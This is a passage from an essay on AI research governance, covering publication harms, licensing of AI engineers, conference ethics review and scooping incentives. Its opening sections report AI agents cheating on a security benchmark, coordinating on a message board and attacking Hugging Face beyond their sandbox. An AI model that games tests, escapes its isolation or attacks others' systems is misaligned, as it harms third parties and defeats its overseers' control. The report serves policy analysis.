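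It may be too early to call the response a failure. Congress took more than a year to pass the law that followed the *Exxon Valdez* spill, and in early December the break-in was less than five months old. A court might also act before Congress does, though its order would bind only OpenAI. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued the company in California in September, asking for an order to keep its agents out of other people's computers. OpenAI said the case had no merit.

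### Did publication cause the harm?

Publication played a small part in the Hugging Face break-in. Once the agents were online, some read the published ExploitGym paper and its code. Most had already found the hidden answers by cheating, which the public code made easy. But according to the paper, an answer counted only if the agent found it by exploiting the intended flaw. The agents warned each other about this on the message board, and many kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had the right answer. OpenAI's own version of the test did not check how they found the answer, so continuing gained them nothing.

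Keeping the paper and code private might therefore have shortened the attack, but it probably would not have prevented it. The agents had been looking for answers online before they read the paper, and without public code, they would have had even more reason to break into places where the answers might be. The main causes were OpenAI's weak isolation and training that had rewarded some kinds of cheating.

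Other candidates suggest the same. In spring 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model was so good at finding security flaws that the company withheld it from the public. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) credited such models with turning a White House that had opposed regulation into a gatekeeper. In June Trump signed an order asking companies for a month's access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Officials were reacting to what a model could do, when no disaster had happened and no paper had revealed a dangerous method.

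Hackers have also used AI to attack water systems. At a utility in Monterrey, Mexico, an AI system guided the attacker towards the network that controls the equipment and tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords, and restricting AI papers would do little to make other utilities do the same. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial security firm, told senators that AI was making such attacks faster and easier, but not necessarily creating new kinds.

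Publication was clearly the problem in two smaller episodes from 2020, which the Partnership on AI described a year later. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology withdrew a dataset of labelled images because some of the labels were slurs. A large group of researchers protested to the publisher Springer about a paper that claimed to predict criminality from photographs of faces. Springer said it had already rejected the paper. Neither episode caused sudden, visible damage or led to a binding rule.

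### Why the proposals cover models

The simplest explanation is that people regulate whatever they saw cause harm. The public saw AI systems break into computers, so politicians proposed shutdown switches, testing before release and incident reporting. The secret cryptography findings of 2026 also fit this explanation, because the knowledge itself was dangerous and the NSA reportedly asked companies to pause the research.

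Some of these proposals come close to publication rules, because they would apply to models whose parameters anyone can download. But Warner's bill would also cover a company that offers a model only through its own website. None of the proposals would stop a researcher from posting a paper that explains how to build a dangerous model.

Older cases fit less neatly with the idea that rules target whatever did the harm. Bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, yet Congress restricted information as well as uranium. In the H5N1 dispute, people worried about two papers, but the American government responded with a rule on experiments. In both cases the new rule resembled an existing plan: the army's secrecy system in 1946, and the NSABB's proposal for reviewing projects in 2012. So the choice of what to regulate may depend less on what did the harm than on which proposal was ready. AI policy experts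 had prepared many ideas about testing models but far fewer about papers. The two explanations are hard to separate in AI, because people who expect harm from models tend to write proposals about models.

In 2021 the Partnership on AI suggested that the field consider an advisory board like the NSABB, which the US government had created because of the attacks of 2001. The Partnership wrote that it "would be preferable not to wait for an equivalent trigger event for AI". Five years later, the closest thing to such a board is the volunteer group that advises on weaknesses in cryptography. The group covers one narrow subject and formed only after AI had started finding such weaknesses.

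A different kind of incident could still make publication central to the debate. OpenAI expects that many other models, including ones anyone can download, will soon match the abilities of those that attacked Hugging Face. If someone used a downloaded model for a serious attack, the decision to publish it would be an obvious cause of the harm. Congress would then have a reason to regulate publication, but would still need a workable proposal.

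## Would licensing AI practitioners make norms enforceable?

Doctors who seriously break their profession's rules can lose the right to practise. Machine-learning researchers don't face this penalty because nobody needs a licence to train a model or write a paper about one. Several scholars want to license AI engineers so that they face real penalties for bad work. Licensing could make norms somewhat more enforceable inside AI companies, but it would have much less effect on research papers, and the most detailed proposal excludes academic research.

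### How a licensed profession enforces its rules

Medicine, civil engineering and similar professions enforce their rules through a system with five parts:

1. People who want to join have to prove their competence, usually with a degree, an exam and supervised experience.
2. The law gives licence holders a monopoly on certain work, such as prescribing drugs or approving the plans for a bridge.
3. The profession has a code of conduct and technical standards.
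4. A board investigates complaints from colleagues and the public, and holds hearings.
5. The board can restrict, suspend or take away a licence.

The other parts depend on the legal monopoly. Becoming a licensed architect in the United States usually takes more than a decade from the start of college, as Bellack (2026) explains in *AI-driven tech layoffs suck, but might lead to certification*. An architect who loses the licence can no longer approve plans, which wastes much of that training.

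One of the best-known disciplinary cases in medicine concerned a 1998 paper in *The Lancet*, in which the British doctor Andrew Wakefield suggested a link between autism and the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. Vaccination rates in Britain fell. In January 2010 the General Medical Council, which licenses British doctors, found that he had put children through invasive tests without proper ethical approval, failed to disclose his work for lawyers preparing a case against the vaccine's makers, and been dishonest about how the children were recruited. The council struck him off in May 2010, which ended his right to practise in Britain.

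The council punished Wakefield for how he treated patients and for dishonesty about his research. It could not have stopped him from publishing the paper, and he did not need a licence to keep campaigning against vaccines in the United States. An accurate paper by a doctor who had followed the rules would probably have given the council no reason to act, even if the results could help someone do harm.

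### The attempt to license software engineers

In 1998 Texas became the first American state to license software engineers. Its engineering board asked the IEEE Computer Society and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large international society for computer scientists, to help it set standards for an exam. In May 1999 the ACM's governing council voted to oppose licensing as "premature". In June 2000 the ACM also left a joint committee with the IEEE society because it thought the committee was focusing too much on the Texas request, according to the ACM's magazine, Communications of the ACM.

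The Texas board told an ACM panel that it wanted licences in order to protect the public. The ACM's main objection was that no exam could do this. *Not Now, Not Like This*, in Communications of the ACM, explained that nobody knew how to test whether a person would write safe programs, and that software had no equivalent of a building code. A licence would therefore give the public false confidence. Some panel members hoped licensing would help the field mature, but the council thought it would do more harm than good.

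The council also had practical objections. The only legal route to a licence was to become a Professional Engineer, which meant passing exams on subjects such as fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. The Texas scheme covered consultants but not the employees of companies that made safety-critical systems, so it left out many of the people whose mistakes could kill. Some council members suspected that the established engineering bodies wanted to control a growing field and collect its fees.

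Four years after Texas began licensing software engineers, two professors at Rice University judged that licensing had produced "practically no effect". They had opposed the idea from the start, but they also reported in *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing* that no student had asked them about it. They thought licences worked best where individuals or small firms served the public directly, as in civil engineering. Companies write most software and can judge for themselves whom to hire.

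A national exam for software engineers followed in 2013. Only 81 people took it in the first five of its seven sittings, according to the National Society of Professional Engineers' *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). In April 2017 it had 15 first-time candidates, while the chemical engineering exam had 317. Only 19 people had registered for the sixth sitting. The exam body, NCEES, announced in 2018 that it would drop the software exam after April 2019.

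IEEE-USA InSight partly blamed the software engineering licence's failure on a general engineering exam that candidates had to pass first, for which many good software engineers lacked the background. Tim Miller of NCEES told the engineers' society that it is hard to persuade anyone to take the exam if state boards do not regulate software engineering. Miller's reason probably matters more, because people would learn the material for the general exam if their jobs depended on it. The failure of a licence that almost nobody needed is therefore weak evidence about how a compulsory one would work.

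### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

By 2019 at least 84 groups had published ethical principles for AI, and many resembled the principles of medical ethics. Brent Mittelstadt (2019) of the University of Oxford argued in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that such principles would achieve less in AI than in medicine, because AI development lacks four things that make medical principles work. The law professor Chinmayi Sharma (2025), who argued in the *Washington University Law Review* for licensing AI engineers, disputes how much some of these differences matter.

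Mittelstadt first argues that doctors share an aim, the health of the patient, and have a legal duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of a patient, and in a private company their main duty is to the shareholders. Those who put the public first often suffer personally for it. Sharma thinks that many engineers already want to do good and that a licence would protect them. An AI company could not make a licensed engineer break the profession's safety rules, just as a hospital cannot make a doctor see twice as many patients if that would mean negligent care.

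Medicine also has a long history of learning from its failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947, for example, set rules for experiments on people after the atrocities of Nazi doctors. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no comparable shared history. But medicine once lacked this history too, so lacking it cannot be a permanent obstacle. Sharma goes further, arguing that a young field should become a profession to mature. The ACM's council had rejected the same argument in 1999.

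Third, medicine has proven ways to turn principles into decisions, including ethics committees and detailed guidance on difficult cases. In AI, people can agree to be "fair" but mean incompatible things by it. Sharma replies that no profession's standards are complete. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing why they work, yet the profession can forbid the worst practices.

Her best example is the hundreds of AI tools that developers built in 2020 to help hospitals with COVID-19. Reviewers found basic errors in how the developers had trained and tested the tools, and judged none ready for use on patients. Experts could recognise those errors, so a licensing board could have punished the developers for them. Publication decisions are harder for a board to judge, because AI researchers did not agree on whether OpenAI should release GPT-2.

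The last difference is accountability. Patients can sue a negligent doctor, and a medical board can take away the doctor's licence. In AI, large teams build each system, so it is often impossible to trace a problem to one person. Sharma thinks a duty to document decisions would help, and points out that malpractice law already divides blame within medical teams. Mittelstadt also cited a study in which the ACM's code of ethics had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students. A wider review of research on codes found that they reduced misconduct only when organisations enforced them and made them part of the workplace culture.

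Mittelstadt and Sharma partly agree, because Mittelstadt also recommended licences for developers of high-risk systems, such as facial recognition for the police. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) builds on his argument and raises the question of who could be held to ethical standards if AI has no defined profession. But Mittelstadt also warned against blaming individuals for problems that their employers cause. If an engineer refuses to approve a model, a company that wants to release it will look for another engineer who will.

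### What the ACM and IEEE can do to their members

Professional societies have no licence to take away, so they can only restrict a member's dealings with the society. IEEE's bylaws (2022) allow it to reprimand members, strip them of a senior rank, suspend them or expel them. Two-thirds of a hearing board must find misconduct, and two-thirds of the directors voting must then confirm it. IEEE can also support engineers who risk their jobs by following its code.

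The ACM can issue a warning, ban someone from its conferences, suspend or expel a member, or stop a member from publishing in some or all of its journals and proceedings. If the case goes to a full hearing, three-quarters of the council must agree. A publishing ban could harm an academic more than expulsion if their field's main conferences belong to the ACM. Of the penalties in these codes, a publishing ban comes closest to one that could enforce a publication norm, although the author could still post a preprint.

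The ACM's code includes a duty to avoid harm, but this is too general for authors to work out which results to withhold. The society also receives few complaints under the code. Communications of the ACM reported in about 2023 that it received 5 to 10 a year, of which 2 to 5 had enough evidence and fell within the code's scope. By comparison, the committee that handles plagiarism and other publishing misconduct received about 100. The ACM keeps most outcomes confidential, and its lawyers warned that revealing more could lead to defamation suits. So outsiders cannot easily learn whether it has ever punished anyone for publishing something dangerous, and other researchers learn little from its decisions about what the code requires.

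BCS, the British computing society, has the same problem. In an article by Turner, a BCS representative promised to discipline any member whom investigators found at fault in the Post Office scandal, in which faulty accounting software led to wrongful prosecutions. But the representative said "we can't stop people from practising", and wanted the government to require a licence to work in important areas of computing, including AI.

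### Recent proposals for AI

Sharma's proposal is the most detailed of those from 2025 and 2026. A federal board of engineers and members of the public would license the people who build commercial AI products. It would decide which tasks need a licence, set technical and ethical standards, and investigate complaints. Training a model would certainly count as AI engineering, but she lets the board decide whether related work, such as gathering the data, also counts.

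After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Sharma repeated her proposal in an interview, *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic 'Oath' for Developers* (Gosier, 2026). She said that a profession would let engineers refuse an order without having to resign. She also called it "not a quick fix", because professions develop as their members meet and share what they know. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Licensing AI Engineers* (Schneier on Security, 2024) that he was not sure licensing was feasible yet.

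Bellack wants certification for software engineers in general because AI agents now write so much of the code. He compares the engineer's new job to that of an architect, who leaves the construction to others but has to produce sound plans and take responsibility for them. Beginners used to start with small fixes that could do little damage, but a beginner with a team of agents can do far more, so Bellack sees a stronger case for checking competence first.

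TIME's *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here's What It Should Say* suggests a voluntary "Hinton Oath", which is milder than licensing. An oath might influence people who already care about safety, but nobody would lose anything by breaking it.

Several other proposals would license or certify companies:

- *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that private bodies certify AI developers who volunteer. In return, the developers would gain protection from lawsuits over other people's misuse of their models, and would lose it if they broke the rules.
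- *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) looks to the certification of aircraft as a model for government approval of AI. Developers would have to show that a model was safe, and approval could apply to training it, releasing its parameters or letting customers use it online.
- The campaign group ControlAI proposes several kinds of licence, including one for training any model that needs more than 10²⁵ computing operations.
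- A model bill that the Cicero Institute, an American policy group, revised in September 2026 would license companies to provide medical care through AI, sometimes without human supervision. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) reports that earlier versions failed in Idaho and Iowa.

The aircraft model comes closest to a publication rule, because it could cover the release of an AI model's parameters. The NSA's idea of security clearances for sensitive cryptography work is the closest, among the measures officials have reportedly considered, to a personal licence.

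### Would a licence cover publication?

Nuclear physicists and biologists never needed a professional licence to publish. In 1940 Gregory Breit's committee held back fission papers by voluntary agreement with journal editors. Later controls relied on the threat of prison in physics and the loss of grants in biology. So the lack of a licence cannot by itself explain why AI has no binding rule on publication. Licensing might still take the place of the threat to withdraw grants, since much of the leading work in AI needs no public funding.

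But professional licences mainly control services to clients. Someone without a medical licence may write about surgery in a journal but may not operate on anyone. Sharma likewise exempts academic research and open-source projects, comparing AI researchers to doctors who study new treatments in a laboratory without treating patients. Under her plan, a university group could publish a dangerous method without putting any licence at risk.

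Professional ethics can also favour openness. Sharma notes that the American Medical Association condemns doctors who withhold new medical knowledge for personal gain, and she wants AI engineers to share information about serious risks across companies. That would probably make AI products safer. But extending the same principle to all research might encourage people to publish results that biologists or cryptographers would hold back.

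Sharma gives an example of a licence restraining publication. If the profession decided that releasing the parameters of highly capable models was against the public interest, she writes, Meta could not force its engineers to release them. This is hard to reconcile with her exemption for open-source work, which would let volunteers release a similar model without a licence. The board would have to treat a company's free model as a commercial product and explain why a similar model from volunteers was less dangerous.

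A licence could still give one named person a duty to refuse to release an unsafe model, a safeguard that AI companies now lack. Sharma suggests that an engineer might put a personal "seal" on a product, much as an architect stamps a plan. The law could require such a seal before a company released a model. An engineer dismissed by one company can join a competitor, but one who lost a licence could not do the same work anywhere in the country. That would give employees a strong reason to resist pressure from their managers, but only if the licensing board had already said which models were too dangerous to release.

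However, an American board could do nothing about researchers abroad, and it would usually act only after a release. *The Lancet* took twelve years to retract Wakefield's paper in full, but readers then knew not to rely on it. If a journal retracted an accurate paper on how to build a dangerous model, readers could still use the method.

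## Who could stop an AI paper from appearing?

In 1940 Gregory Breit's committee could hold back a fission paper by writing to a journal editor. Nobody in AI has that power. Risky research passes several gatekeepers before it becomes public, but most of them check for something other than danger, and an author can usually get round them. The main exception is the author's employer.

One real project shows the route. Stanford HAI (2024), Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, described a group that wanted to build a program to predict how toxic new chemicals would be. Such a program could help drug developers discard harmful compounds early, but it could also help a poisoner find them. These are the institutions that could get in the way of a project like this:

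| Gatekeeper | What it can refuse | Usual grounds | How an author can get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funder | Money | Weak science, sometimes ethics | Find other money, or do work that costs little |
| University ethics board | Permission to do research on people | Risk to those people | Most AI projects never need its permission |
| Employer | Permission to publish, and use of its computers, data and models | Anything, including commercial interest | Resign, usually leaving the work behind |
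| Conference or journal | A place in its programme or pages, and the prestige | Weak science, rarely ethics | Submit elsewhere or post a preprint |
| Preprint server | A listing | Off-topic or unscholarly work | Use a personal website |
| Code or model host | Storage and downloads | Illegal or abusive content, malware | Use another host |

### Why ethics boards seldom apply

American universities have ethics boards, called institutional review boards, which approve research on people before it starts. They grew out of scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades, so their job is to protect the people in studies. Training a program on chemical data doesn't involve studying people. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, explained that many boards therefore decline to review AI projects.

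Even if volunteers tested the toxicity program and a board had to approve the tests, the board would not assess what a poisoner might do with the results. Under the federal regulations in the eCFR, the government's online rulebook, a board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. This restriction is sensible, because without it a board could block a study whose political implications its members disliked. But it also stops boards from considering most of the harm that people fear from AI papers.

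SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health department on research ethics, has urged boards to reduce the risks that research poses to people who are not its subjects. That would help, for example, a bystander whose data researchers collect, but probably not someone poisoned years later by a reader of the paper. In any case, the committee can only advise.

### Review as a condition of funding

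Funders can ask wider questions. The European Union reviewed the ethics of every proposal in line for funding under Horizon 2020, its research programme for 2014 to 2020. According to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*, applicants filled in a checklist of possible problems, and at least two outside experts screened the proposals that needed a closer look.

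Stanford set up a review specifically for harm to society in 2020. Anyone who applies for an AI grant from the university's institute must describe the harm the project might do and how the team will reduce it. Once the institute has chosen the proposals it wants to fund, at least two academics from different fields read each statement, rate their concern from 1 to 5 and write comments. They send the more worrying proposals back for a response, sometimes more than once. The institute releases no money until the review ends. The reviewers can recommend against a grant, but the institute makes the final decision.

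The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. It asked for a response on all six large grants and on 10 of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported every project. Of the 23 lead researchers who answered a survey, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. A few had applied partly because of the review, so the group may have been unusually sympathetic to it.

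By November 2024 the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million. Stanford HAI reported that deliberate misuse came up as a risk in 61% of its projects. A rule that stopped every project with that risk would therefore stop most of them.

The toxicity group noticed the danger while filling in the form. It promised to publicise the tool's proper uses and monitor its use, but the panel wanted stronger measures because the tool would be so attractive to malicious users. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, and concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate. They returned to the panel, which developed its own framework for dealing with misuse of AI in biomedicine.

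No other gatekeeper in the table would likely have started that conversation, which took place before the group had anything to publish. But a review this early can't catch unexpected results, such as a dangerous method that comes out of a harmless-looking project two years later. It also does more to change the research than to restrict the paper. For example, a team building a workplace stress sensor promised to explain its privacy protections in every paper, which meant publishing more. And researchers who dislike the panel's conditions can apply for a different grant.

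### The impact statements of 2020

Conferences see the finished paper, and NeurIPS has tried harder than most to make authors think about harm. In 2020 it required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact on society, good and bad. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) notes that authors got little official guidance on how to write one.

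Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words. About 10% of all papers, and 25% of theory papers, in effect opted out, for instance by stating that the requirement was "not applicable". NeurIPS had allowed this for very theoretical work.

The statements also leaned positive, with synonyms of "positive" appearing 4.6 times on average and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. Counting words is crude, since an author who denies any negative effects still uses the word "negative". But the result fits the Partnership on AI's warning that authors may play down risks to get a paper accepted. Ashurst and colleagues thought that authors also had little reason to engage deeply, though some did, and a few wrote thorough analyses.

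When the Partnership on AI consulted researchers around that time, some thought the consequences of their work were not their concern. Others felt responsible but did not know what to do.

NeurIPS dropped the compulsory statement in 2021, saying that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. Authors now complete a checklist, which originally included a question about whether they had discussed possible negative effects on society, alongside questions about reproducibility and good scientific practice. NeurIPS (2026) says in its current handbook that answering "no" to some questions is typically not a reason to reject a paper. It also tells reviewers to reward authors who are candid about harm, as the Partnership on AI had recommended. But any discussion of harm now counts toward the page limit, which leaves less room for the results.

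### Ethics review at NeurIPS

NeurIPS also introduced ethics reviews in 2020. If a technical reviewer flags a paper, specialists in ethics comment on it, and the organisers consider their comments. In the first year, only papers with strong technical reviews qualified for ethics review. The blog Computational Complexity (2021) reproduced the organisers' report on that year, and *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) described the next. NeurIPS (2023) published figures for 2022 and 2023.

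| Year | Papers submitted | Papers flagged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9,467 | 13 received an ethics review | 4 rejected, 7 accepted on conditions |
| 2021 | 9,122 | 265 | 1 rejected, 8 accepted on conditions |
| 2022 | 10,858 | 474 | Rejection or conditions recommended for 4 dataset papers |
| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 | Not given |

The figures for 2022 and 2023 include a separate track for datasets and benchmarks, while the earlier ones cover only the main track. Luccioni and colleagues, who ran the 2022 review, counted 500 flagged papers instead of 474.

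NAACL, a language-processing conference, had similar results in 2021. Its reviewers sent 143 of 1,797 main-track papers to the ethics committee. According to *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process*, the conference conditionally accepted seven papers and eventually rejected one of them.

Few of these cases were about dangerous knowledge. Reviewers flagged 395 main-track papers at NeurIPS in 2023, citing bias or discrimination for 122 of them and harmful applications for only 76. The 2021 reviewers found that some authors had published attacks on working systems without properly warning the operators, which breaks the custom of coordinated disclosure. Reviewers can check whether authors followed that custom more easily than they can check a prediction about misuse.

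A 2021 experiment at NeurIPS showed how much depended on which reviewers a paper got. Two separate committees reviewed the same 882 papers. One flagged 23 and the other 22, but they agreed on only three. Flagging at random would have produced an overlap of less than one paper, so the committees agreed more than chance would predict, but not enough for authors to know whether their papers would be flagged. The organisers also had to search submissions for keywords late in the process to find problems that reviewers had missed.

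False alarms are common too. Luccioni and colleagues found no apparent ethical issue in 103 of the 419 main-track papers that reviewers flagged in 2022. The *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* say that a "huge majority" of flags in ACL Rolling Review, a review system for language-processing conferences, come without a justification.

NeurIPS has meanwhile more than doubled in size. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that the main track received 21,575 papers in 2025 and accepted 5,290. That growth need not overwhelm the ethics reviewers. If technical reviewers flagged papers at the 2023 rate of 3.2%, about 690 would need an ethics review. With two ethics reviewers for each paper and five papers for each reviewer, NeurIPS would need about 280 people, and 396 volunteered in 2023. NeurIPS would have more trouble getting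 20,000 technical reviewers, many of them inexperienced, to recognise a dangerous paper.

NeurIPS can punish authors when it wants to. In 2025 it overturned decisions in 11 cases because a co-author had been a grossly negligent reviewer. That is more papers than it is known to have rejected on ethical grounds in any year. Negligent reviewing is easy to prove, and the conference depends on reviewers doing their job.

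### What the conferences forbid in 2026

NeurIPS now has a written code of ethics. The conference does not accept research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal, and it prohibits work that "builds upon or facilitates illegal activity". It can reject a paper that breaks the code, withdraw one it has already published, tell the author's university or employer, and pass the author's name to other conferences.

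Under the handbook, only the programme chairs can reject a technically sound paper on ethics alone, and only in extreme cases. Whether a paper could be rejected on those grounds had troubled participants in 2022. NeurIPS (2026) told prospective ethics reviewers that the process was "not a disciplinary or punitive process" and that rejections were rare. In past cases the conference gave the authors detailed guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit the paper.

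The toxicity program would probably pass, because its main purpose is to make chemicals safer. The ban on facilitating illegal activity is harder to interpret, because it could literally cover any tool that criminals find useful. NeurIPS can't mean that, since it separately allows authors to release models with a high risk of misuse if they add safeguards. It also expects every paper to come with enough information for others to reproduce the results. An author who withholds a dangerous detail may meet the expectation about safeguards but not the one about reproducibility.

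The other two leading machine-learning conferences also rely mainly on authors' judgement. ICML required an impact statement in 2024 and 2025, but offered a stock sentence for authors who thought their work raised no unusual concerns. ICLR requires authors to follow a code of ethics, but lets them decide whether to add a statement.

A paper can still reach readers if NeurIPS rejects it. The conference lets authors post a preprint before it makes a decision. After a rejection, they can choose to have the paper published on OpenReview, the website NeurIPS uses for reviewing, where it is marked as rejected but anyone can read it.

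### Preprints, code and models

ArXiv rejects papers that its volunteer moderators find off topic or unscholarly, but predicting misuse is not the moderators' job. In October 2025 its computer-science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers that had not passed peer review, because AI tools had made them so easy to produce. ArXiv can therefore tighten its rules quickly when submissions threaten to overwhelm its moderators. Screening for danger would be much harder, because a moderator would have to understand each paper well enough to imagine how it could be misused.

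If arXiv started refusing dangerous papers, authors could post them elsewhere. In *Nyskapende KI-forskning publiseres uten kontroll*, an article on the Norwegian technology site Digi.no, Nyborg (2026) reported that more and more AI researchers were turning to platforms with no quality control.

For many findings, the code or the trained model matters more than the paper. Someone who wants to misuse the toxicity program would much rather download it than rebuild it from a description. The companies that host these files have rules against illegal and abusive content and sometimes enforce them. In 2022, a machine-learning YouTuber trained a language model on posts from 4chan, a forum notorious for racism, and uploaded it to Hugging Face. The company first restricted access to the model and then blocked downloads, but people who already had a copy could keep it and share it.

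Hugging Face also lets authors approve each person who wants to download a model. This is close to what the Partnership on AI meant by releasing code only to vetted users, but each author decides whether to require approval.

In 2021 GitHub, the main site for sharing code, removed a program that exploited a serious flaw in Microsoft's email software. Microsoft had already issued a patch, but many customers had not installed it and attacks were under way. Security researchers protested, partly because Microsoft owns GitHub. After consulting them, GitHub changed its rules to allow code that is useful for both research and attacks, while keeping the right to restrict it during an active attack. The removal may well have been justified on safety grounds, but it also spared Microsoft embarrassment, and outsiders could not tell which reason had counted for more.

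### Employers and their reasons

Outsiders face the same difficulty with AI companies, which have far more control over their employees' papers than any conference does. A company can refuse permission to publish, and a researcher who resigns in protest usually can't take the model or data. Universities rarely check what their academics publish, and most expect them to publish a lot.

Ashurst and colleagues found that 61% of the papers NeurIPS accepted in 2020 had only academic authors, 6% had only industry authors and 32% had both. Google alone had at least one author on 13% of the papers. Companies therefore had a potential veto over nearly two-fifths of the papers at a leading conference. Their influence is probably greater than that, because counts of published papers leave out research they chose not to publish.

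Companies and universities also have different ideas of what a paper is for. Academics need publications to get jobs, and other academics expect to be able to check the results. For a company, a paper can also be an advertisement. In *AI companies have hijacked academic norms*, Yates (2026) accused AI companies of using scientific publications to create excitement before they sell shares to the public. Yates, an independent researcher, offered an opinion rather than a study, but academics had made a similar complaint about GPT-2.

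OpenAI's later models show how closely safety and commercial motives can be mixed. The company's paper on GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, had the longest impact statement at NeurIPS in 2020, at 4,337 words. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 instead of releasing its parameters, which let the company cut off customers who misused the model and also stopped competitors from copying it. When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in 2023, it gave almost no details of how it had built the model, citing both competition and safety.

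A company's motive for withholding work is easier to judge in some cases than it is with GPT-4. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI kept secret in 2026 were not an obvious product, and publishing them would have brought the companies scientific credit, so safety is the more plausible motive. A company could also make its explanation more believable by giving outside researchers access to what it withholds, or by stating the conditions under which it would publish. It would lose little by doing either if safety were its only reason for withholding the work, but could lose much more if it were protecting a product.

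## Why do researchers and companies publish so fast, and when do they stop?

An employer can stop a paper more easily than a conference can, but for most of the 2010s the leading AI companies let their researchers publish a great deal. Researchers wanted the credit for publishing a result first, and companies that stopped them from publishing risked losing them to companies that allowed it. Since about 2023, several of these companies have revealed much less about how they build their best systems, mainly to stay ahead of competitors.

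### Credit for being first

Scientists cannot own a discovery the way inventors own a patent. In 1957 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that the only property right they have is "the recognition by others of the scientist's distinctive part" in the discovery. That is why scientists care so much about priority, and why Newton and Leibniz fought over who invented calculus.

The economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David treated priority as a system of incentives. Private companies have little reason to pay for basic research, because it rarely leads straight to a product and anyone can use a finding for free once it is public. Priority helps solve this problem by rewarding scientists only if they disclose what they found. Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996) described the priority rule as an incentive scheme for disclosure. In *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science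 and Technology*, Dasgupta and David contrasted science with technology, where people want to earn money from their discoveries and are in less of a hurry to reveal them. A machine-learning researcher who leaves a university for a company may move from the system of science to that of technology while doing the same work.

Dasgupta and David also explained why the runner-up might get little or no credit. Once a result is public, a second team cannot prove that it would have succeeded without reading the first team's paper. So researchers who withhold a dangerous result may lose all credit for it if someone else publishes it.

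### What it costs to be beaten

Measuring that loss requires pairs of teams that finished the same work at about the same time. Such pairs are hard to find because a team that has been beaten often abandons its paper. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found them in the Protein Data Bank, an archive of 3D structures of proteins and other large biological molecules.

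Nearly all journals require authors to deposit a structure in the archive before publication. The archive records the date but hides the structure, even from the journal's reviewers, until the paper comes out, usually two to six months later. Hill and Stein looked for pairs of teams that had each deposited the same or a very similar structure before the other's became public, so neither could have copied the other's from the archive. The team whose structure came out first won the race, and the other was "scooped".

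One study found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects. In one 2013 race, teams at the University of California, Irvine, and Leiden University deposited nearly identical structures a week apart. Irvine's structure came out two months before Leiden's. The Irvine paper appeared in *Science* and received 52 citations in five years, while Leiden's appeared in a less prominent journal and received 39.

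On average, scooped papers received 21% fewer citations than the winners and were nearly 20% less likely to appear in one of the top ten journals. That is a real loss, but the loser still got about 44% of the pair's citations, so the winner did not take everything. Structural biologists expected much worse when Hill and Stein surveyed 822 of them:

| | What researchers expected | What Hill and Stein measured |
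|---|---|---|
| Chance of being scooped between submission and publication | 27% | 3% |
| Chance of publishing a scooped paper | 67% | 85% |
| Citations lost by a scooped paper | 59% | 21% |

The share of citations a researcher can expect to lose by waiting to publish is roughly the chance of being scooped multiplied by the share lost if scooped. Researchers expected to lose about 16% of their citations on average, but the true figure was about 0.6%. The calculation leaves out papers that never appear, and a delay for safety might last much longer than an ordinary journal review, which would raise the risk of being scooped. But researchers decide when to publish based on their fear of being scooped, and Hill and Stein thought better information might ease that fear.

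Being scooped also hurt some scientists more than others. Scooped scientists received 20% fewer citations to their later work, but the loss was 34% for novices and 16% for veterans. A well-known laboratory that beat an obscure one received 65% of the pair's citations, while an obscure laboratory that beat a well-known one received only 46%. A rule requiring everyone to wait would therefore be hardest on novices and obscure laboratories, who have the least to fall back on.

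A companion study, *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025), found that the most promising structures attracted more competition, and that teams completed them faster and to a lower standard. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first. This suggests employers can reduce the pressure by changing what they reward.

### How far this applies to machine learning

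The 21% figure probably does not apply to machine learning. A protein has one correct structure, so the second paper on it adds little. Hill and Stein thought the penalty might be smaller in fields where two teams can answer the same question in different ways, and machine learning is often like that. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane describes a typical project as one that changes part of a familiar technique and tests the new model on standard tasks. Two teams can reach similar scores by different methods, and both papers may be worth reading.

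A new method that beats the best known score loses much of its appeal if another method has already beaten that score by more. The field also moves so fast that a paper left unpublished for six months may be out of date.

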